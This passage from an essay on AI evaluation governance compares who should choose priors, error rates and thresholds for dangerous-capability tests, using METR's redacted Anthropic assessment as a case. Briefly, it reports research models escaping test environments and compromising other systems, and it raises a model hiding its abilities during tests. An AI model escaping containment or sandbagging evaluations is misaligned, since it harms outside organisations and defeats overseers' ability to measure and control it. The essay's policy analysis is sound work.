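Responsibility for the prior is harder to divide. When there are good records of comparable models, the prior can be a statement of fact, and the analyst can follow the advice of Winkler and colleagues to estimate honestly and apply caution when making the decision. For a new kind of dangerous task, there may be no such records. One expert could defend the uniform prior, under which a model passes after 28 straight failures, and another could defend Beta(2, 8), under which it needs 37. There is no evidence for preferring either, so whoever chooses is deciding whether the developer should pay for nine more attempts or the public should carry a little more risk. Statisticians could draw up the range of defensible priors, but a public body should choose from it and give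 its reasons.

### Value choices inside a score

Values also affect what evaluators measure. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include some used in medicine, education and policing, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines four choices involved in this requirement: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the threshold. Its running example is an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer.

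Suppose 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas. An app that calls every mole harmless is right 99.8% of the time. A second app finds 18 of the 20 melanomas but also raises 500 false alarms, so it is right only 95% of the time. The first app is more accurate but useless. The second is better if missing a melanoma is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a ratio exists is controversial, because it puts a patient's death and the health system's efficiency on one scale.

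The choice of error bars can involve values too. When a test set contains several photographs of each patient, splitting the data by patient better shows how the app will do on new patients, much as Miller's clustered errors account for several questions about one passage. But splitting this way makes it harder to balance the test set for image properties. If some groups of patients are scarce in the data, the score and its interval may not describe how well the app works for them.

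In most cases the provider of a high-risk system may assess its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the EU's forthcoming technical standards to prescribe procedures and leave the value choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. They want providers to document the value judgements behind their measures. Officials could then object to those judgements, but companies would still make them first, and patients would have no say in them.

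### Rules or case-by-case judgement

Once a public body has chosen its limit and error rates, it can require every developer to use the same analysis or let an official judge each developer's own. Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira compared these approaches for drug regulation in *Rules versus Standards* (2019), using a distinction from law. A speed limit is a rule, which drivers know in advance. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court may decide what it required only after an accident.

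Andreoletti and Teira respond to philosophers who want regulators to weigh many kinds of evidence instead of relying on randomised trials. They argue that this flexibility would cost much more than the present system, and that comparing the evidence alone leaves those costs out. They propose judging any scheme by concrete results, such as how often the regulator's decisions turn out wrong.

Teira has also defended conventional trials on grounds of impartiality. The company, the regulator and the patients want different things from a trial, and if they agree on the procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour, the loser has less reason to suspect bias. A fixed rule stops the company from picking the analysis that suits it and officials from doing the company a favour. Ben Recht takes a related view in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), treating the tests used in clinical trials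 as policies that people set before the data arrive. He thinks this makes much of the dispute over how to interpret p-values unnecessary.

A rule sometimes rejects a good analysis or a safe model. Suppose an official may excuse a single success in 30 attempts if the developer shows that it was a fluke. A perceptive official might excuse 80% of the single successes by models with a 1% success rate, but only 20% of those by models at the limit. This would raise the pass rate from 74% to 92% for models at 1%, and from 4.2% to 7.1% for models at the limit. A gullible official who excused 80% in both cases would pass 15.5% of the models at the limit.

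The 46-attempt test, which allows one success, also passes 92% of models with a 1% success rate, but only 4.8% of those at the limit. Extra attempts can therefore substitute for an official's good judgment, and nobody has to establish whether the official has it. This is a strong argument for rules when extra attempts are easy to run, but a much weaker one for trials with human participants.

Defenders of judgement can reply that AI changes faster than drugs. A rule written for one generation of tests may be useless for the next, and developers can tune their models to whatever the rule measures. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warn that rigid requirements could hold back a young field and might do harm. ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI.) Rules also require judgement, since someone has to decide whether a crash in the test environment justifies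 repeating an attempt.

The reply shows that rules need frequent revision, but not that officials should revise them while a particular developer is waiting for a verdict. A regulator could review its rules every few months and apply the current version to everyone until the next review, which would keep most of the impartiality that Teira values.

### Seven candidates

Any of the following could have the final say on methods. The entries are rough, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

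| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the model best | Poor | To owners, and to courts after harm | Fastest |
| Outside evaluators | High if they get access | Partial | Mainly through reputation | Weeks |
| Journals | Good on methods, but reviewers vary | Usually good | To readers | Months |
| Regulators | Often short of statisticians | Good unless industry captures them | To legislatures and courts | Slow to write rules, faster to apply them |
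| Standards bodies | Broad | Mixed, since industry takes part | To their members | Often years |
| Statistical societies | High on methods, lower on AI models | Usually good | To their members | Slow |
| No gatekeeper | Whoever takes an interest | Mixed | Nobody in particular | Fast, but no single verdict |

Developers have the data and the staff, but their statistics aren't always good. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

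That review also shows what outside evaluators can add, but they usually need the developer's permission. For a September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

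Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies had committed by late September to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that losing any one funder would not force an auditor to close.

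Journals can judge methods carefully, but they depend on authors to provide the evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz observes that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He cites recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or reproduced what happened. A journal could refuse to publish such a finding without the data, but readers would then know even less.

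#### Publishing everything and appointing nobody

Recht's work offers some support for having no gatekeeper. He has argued that machine learning advanced by sharing datasets and comparing scores on held-out examples, with little help from classical inference. In 2019 he and three colleagues built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet to see whether years of competition had made the old scores meaningless. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower in accuracy on the new test, but those that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one.

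This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know which of two models is better. But a safety limit applies to the rate itself, so underestimating a model's success rate on dangerous tasks by 11 points would matter a great deal.

Open data can also expose mistakes that a gatekeeper missed. Nguyen and Fithian could test the shape of METR's time-horizon curve only because they had the results for each task. But when many analysts publish different answers, a regulator still has to allow or refuse the release. If the regulator has no rule for choosing among those answers, a developer can cite whichever one it likes.

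### The Royal Statistical Society's proposals

Regulators have the best claim to make the value judgements, because legislatures can instruct them and courts can overrule them. Some may already have the authority. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement provides the mandate for more rigorous evaluation. It is less clear whether regulators have the skill.

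The Royal Statistical Society, the main British association of statisticians, recommends in its March paper, *AI is Statistics* (2026), that regulators adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI systems. The framework would require them to quantify uncertainty, analyse subgroups and test for robustness. In its July paper, *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), the society calls for each regulator to have statistical expertise, possibly from a shared pool, and the power to make firms generate evidence about how their systems perform. It also wants part of the government to check regularly whether each regulator has the statistical ability its job requires.

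The shared pool and the power to demand evidence are the most useful of these proposals. With a pool, a small regulator would not need to hire a specialist for a few cases a year. With the power to demand new evidence, the regulator could order another 30 attempts with a better prompt, whereas an official limited to existing documents could only object to the original prompt.

The society is less convincing about thresholds. In its March paper, it argues that the assessment of AI becomes subjective without statistical evaluation, and that measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability could be combined into a single score for which statistical tests "can provide objective thresholds". A test can show whether a score is above a threshold, but somebody has to decide how much unfairness a gain in accuracy would justify. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combined scores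 make such choices harder for outsiders to see. The society's members would also fill many of the new jobs, which doesn't make its advice wrong but is a reason to let someone else set the thresholds.

The framework also does not specify which school of statistics to use. The American Statistical Association's disputes over p-values suggest that a statistical society would struggle to choose one quickly. A society is better placed to nominate experts and check a regulator's reasoning than to decide cases.

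### Evaluations presented as standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a medical device, that experts draw up and a recognised body publishes. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments now talk about AI evaluations as if they were such standards. In other industries, people agree on a standard before evaluating products against it. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and takes the standard's place, although few people have agreed to it.

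Abdu and Jacobs argue that treating evaluations as standards shifts power to AI companies. People who write evaluations then look qualified to set standards, even on subjects such as child safety or elections, where AI researchers have no special expertise. Companies can also choose the benchmarks that suit them, because new ones appear constantly and nobody agrees on which to use. As an example, Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and giving technical experts, especially those in industry, a central role in it.

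Their essay analyses how people talk, so it doesn't measure how much power has moved. Amodei's statement was also true, whatever its effect. But their argument applies directly to statistics. If a developer describes its own 5% cutoff as "standard practice", readers may not notice that the developer has decided how often an unsafe model may pass.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem. Industry has often dominated standard-setting too, and from around the 1980s small groups of firms began to skip wider deliberation to move faster. They want policymakers to agree on standards before adopting evaluations, and to involve experts in the relevant harms and the people affected. According to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), AISI intends to publish a set of international technical standards for discussion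 before the G20 meeting in Miami. These standards are a current test of Abdu and Jacobs's proposal.

#### A European taskforce

Paskov and colleagues proposed a more specific body in 2024, a taskforce of independent researchers that would be either part of the AI Act's scientific panel or under its advisory forum. Its members would come from universities, civil society, auditing firms and government, and industry experts could join only if the taskforce sat under the forum. It would publish updated standards for evaluations, perhaps every twelve months, including requirements for sample size, statistical power and hypothesis tests. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after release.

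Annual revision would largely address the complaint that rules go out of date. Paskov and colleagues also list ways the taskforce could fail. It might not match industry salaries, its procedures might be too slow, the extra work might discourage new evaluators, and it might give people a false sense of security.

The taskforce would also have a conflict of interest, because it would approve and review outside evaluators while some of its members worked for auditing firms. Those members could be judging competitors or their own employers. One remedy would be to let auditors advise on methods but not decide who may practise. The proposal also combines the technical and the political decision, because the taskforce would be choosing a tolerable error rate when it wrote requirements for statistical significance, unless someone else had already set one.

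### An assessment that outsiders cannot check

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, reviewed internal data and took no payment.

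METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR based this partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

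*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small but important difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and no statistical method could separate 1.97 from 2 with uncertainty this large. Neither Anthropic nor its critics could show which side of 2 the true factor was on, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the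 company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second analyst would be most useful.

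*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels METR's range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", although METR seems to have offered it as a judgement. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) The label makes the range look more precise than it did when METR published it. Readers who don't have the evidence can't see how METR arrived at the range and can only repeat it.

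A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

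#### What a method can settle without the data

Suppose a developer made 60 attempts at the dangerous task in the running example and disclosed only 30, all failures. The exact 95% upper limit on the success rate across all 60 would be 4.9% if the other 30 were also failures, and 61% if they were all successes. A Bayesian could put a prior on the missing results, but the prior would then determine the answer. An e-value would lose its guarantee, which requires the complete record. There is therefore no point in choosing among these methods until someone has seen the missing attempts.

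Readers who trust an evaluator can learn from its verdict, but only as much as its reliability allows. Suppose an evaluator reaches the right conclusion nine times in ten, whichever conclusion is right. Its verdict alone then gives readers a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, even if the evidence it saw favoured that verdict by 1,000 to 1. If a second, equally reliable evaluator agreed, the ratio would rise to 81 to 1, provided that the two evaluators' errors were independent. The second verdict would add little if both had relied on the same misleading briefing from the company.

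Redaction therefore limits what the public can know more than what a regulator can know. A regulator with the legal power to read everything could check METR's reasoning without publishing it, much as the FDA sees data that drug companies keep from their competitors. Granting Byrne's request for a confidential copy would give a parliamentary committee some of this access, though the committee would need expert help to use it.

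Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, which run on protected hardware so that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the test prompts. This would suit the running example, since neither side would have to hand over anything valuable before the 30 attempts. It wouldn't have helped much with METR's assessment, which drew on interviews and internal records as well as test scores.

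### Three ways to share the decision

#### A default analysis and a declared alternative

A regulator could require one default analysis and let the developer name an alternative before the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a similar approach for the test itself, in which an auditor runs both a standard setup and the company's preferred one and reports both results.

The danger arises when the two analyses disagree. In the running example, the exact test passes only a model with no successes, while the mixture prior described earlier also passes a model with one. If passing either analysis were enough, 18% of models at the limit would pass, and the default would be useless.

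A better arrangement would let the alternative earn the developer more testing. The rule might be:

1. A model with no successes in 30 attempts passes.
2. A model with exactly one success gets 28 more attempts if the declared alternative passes it.
3. It passes if all 28 fail. Every other model fails.

Under this rule, a model at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time (4.98%). A model with a 1% rate passes 91% of the time instead of 74%, and its test takes about 36 attempts on average. The developer gets some benefit from its preferred method without the regulator having to agree with it.

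#### Two independent teams

Two teams could analyse the same records without conferring, to show whether the conclusion depends on choices that the protocol left open. If the teams disagreed, they would often find that they had been estimating different things. Agreement is less informative if the teams trained in the same place or use the same AI model. In Gao and Xiao's study, for instance, almost all the OpenAI agents made the same debatable choice.

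Teams that also run their own attempts can catch more, such as a weak prompt or a marking error. But requiring the model to pass each team's test separately would be wasteful. If each team made 30 attempts and tolerated no successes, a model with a 1% success rate would pass both tests only 55% of the time. If the regulator instead pooled 30 attempts from one team and 31 from the other, and tolerated two successes, the same model would pass 98% of the time and a model at the limit would pass 4.9% of the time. The pooled test assumes that both teams use the same setup, so they would have to agree on it first or report their results separately.

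Using two teams costs roughly twice as much as using one. The expense is reasonable when a decision cannot be reversed, or when the public cannot check the first team's work, as in an assessment like METR's. The second team would need the same access as the first, and the company should not choose it.

#### A standing panel

In the third design, a panel would decide, before any developer applies, which methods evaluators may use. Anyone could propose a method by submitting its code. The panel would run the code on simulated evaluations that the proposer had not seen, including ones where the model is exactly at the limit, the questions come in groups or the runs are not independent.

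This takes little compute, but the panel would need to run enough simulations. In the running example, Wilson's interval passes 7.2% of the models at the limit, against a target of 5%. In 200 simulated tests, its observed error rate could easily fall between 4% and 11%, so the panel might approve it by mistake. With 10,000 tests, the observed rate would almost always be between 6.7% and 7.7%.

The panel would include statisticians and people who know how AI evaluations go wrong, but nobody employed by a developer under review. It would publish its simulations and reasons, and it could withdraw approval if someone found a flaw, as Arawjo did with the method that performed worse on larger tests. A public body would set the limit and the tolerable error rates, so that the panel would not be making policy when it called a method acceptable.

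The panel would still have to make some value judgements about which simulated worlds are realistic enough to matter. For example, a method might work except when a model hides its abilities during tests, and members could disagree about how seriously to take that case. Developers and critics should therefore be able to propose scenarios, and the panel should publish the results for each one, not just the average.

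A panel would suit tests that many developers use in the same form. It would be less useful for a one-off investigation like METR's, which combined interviews, trends and judgement in a way that would be hard to simulate. A second team with full access is a more practical check on that kind of work.
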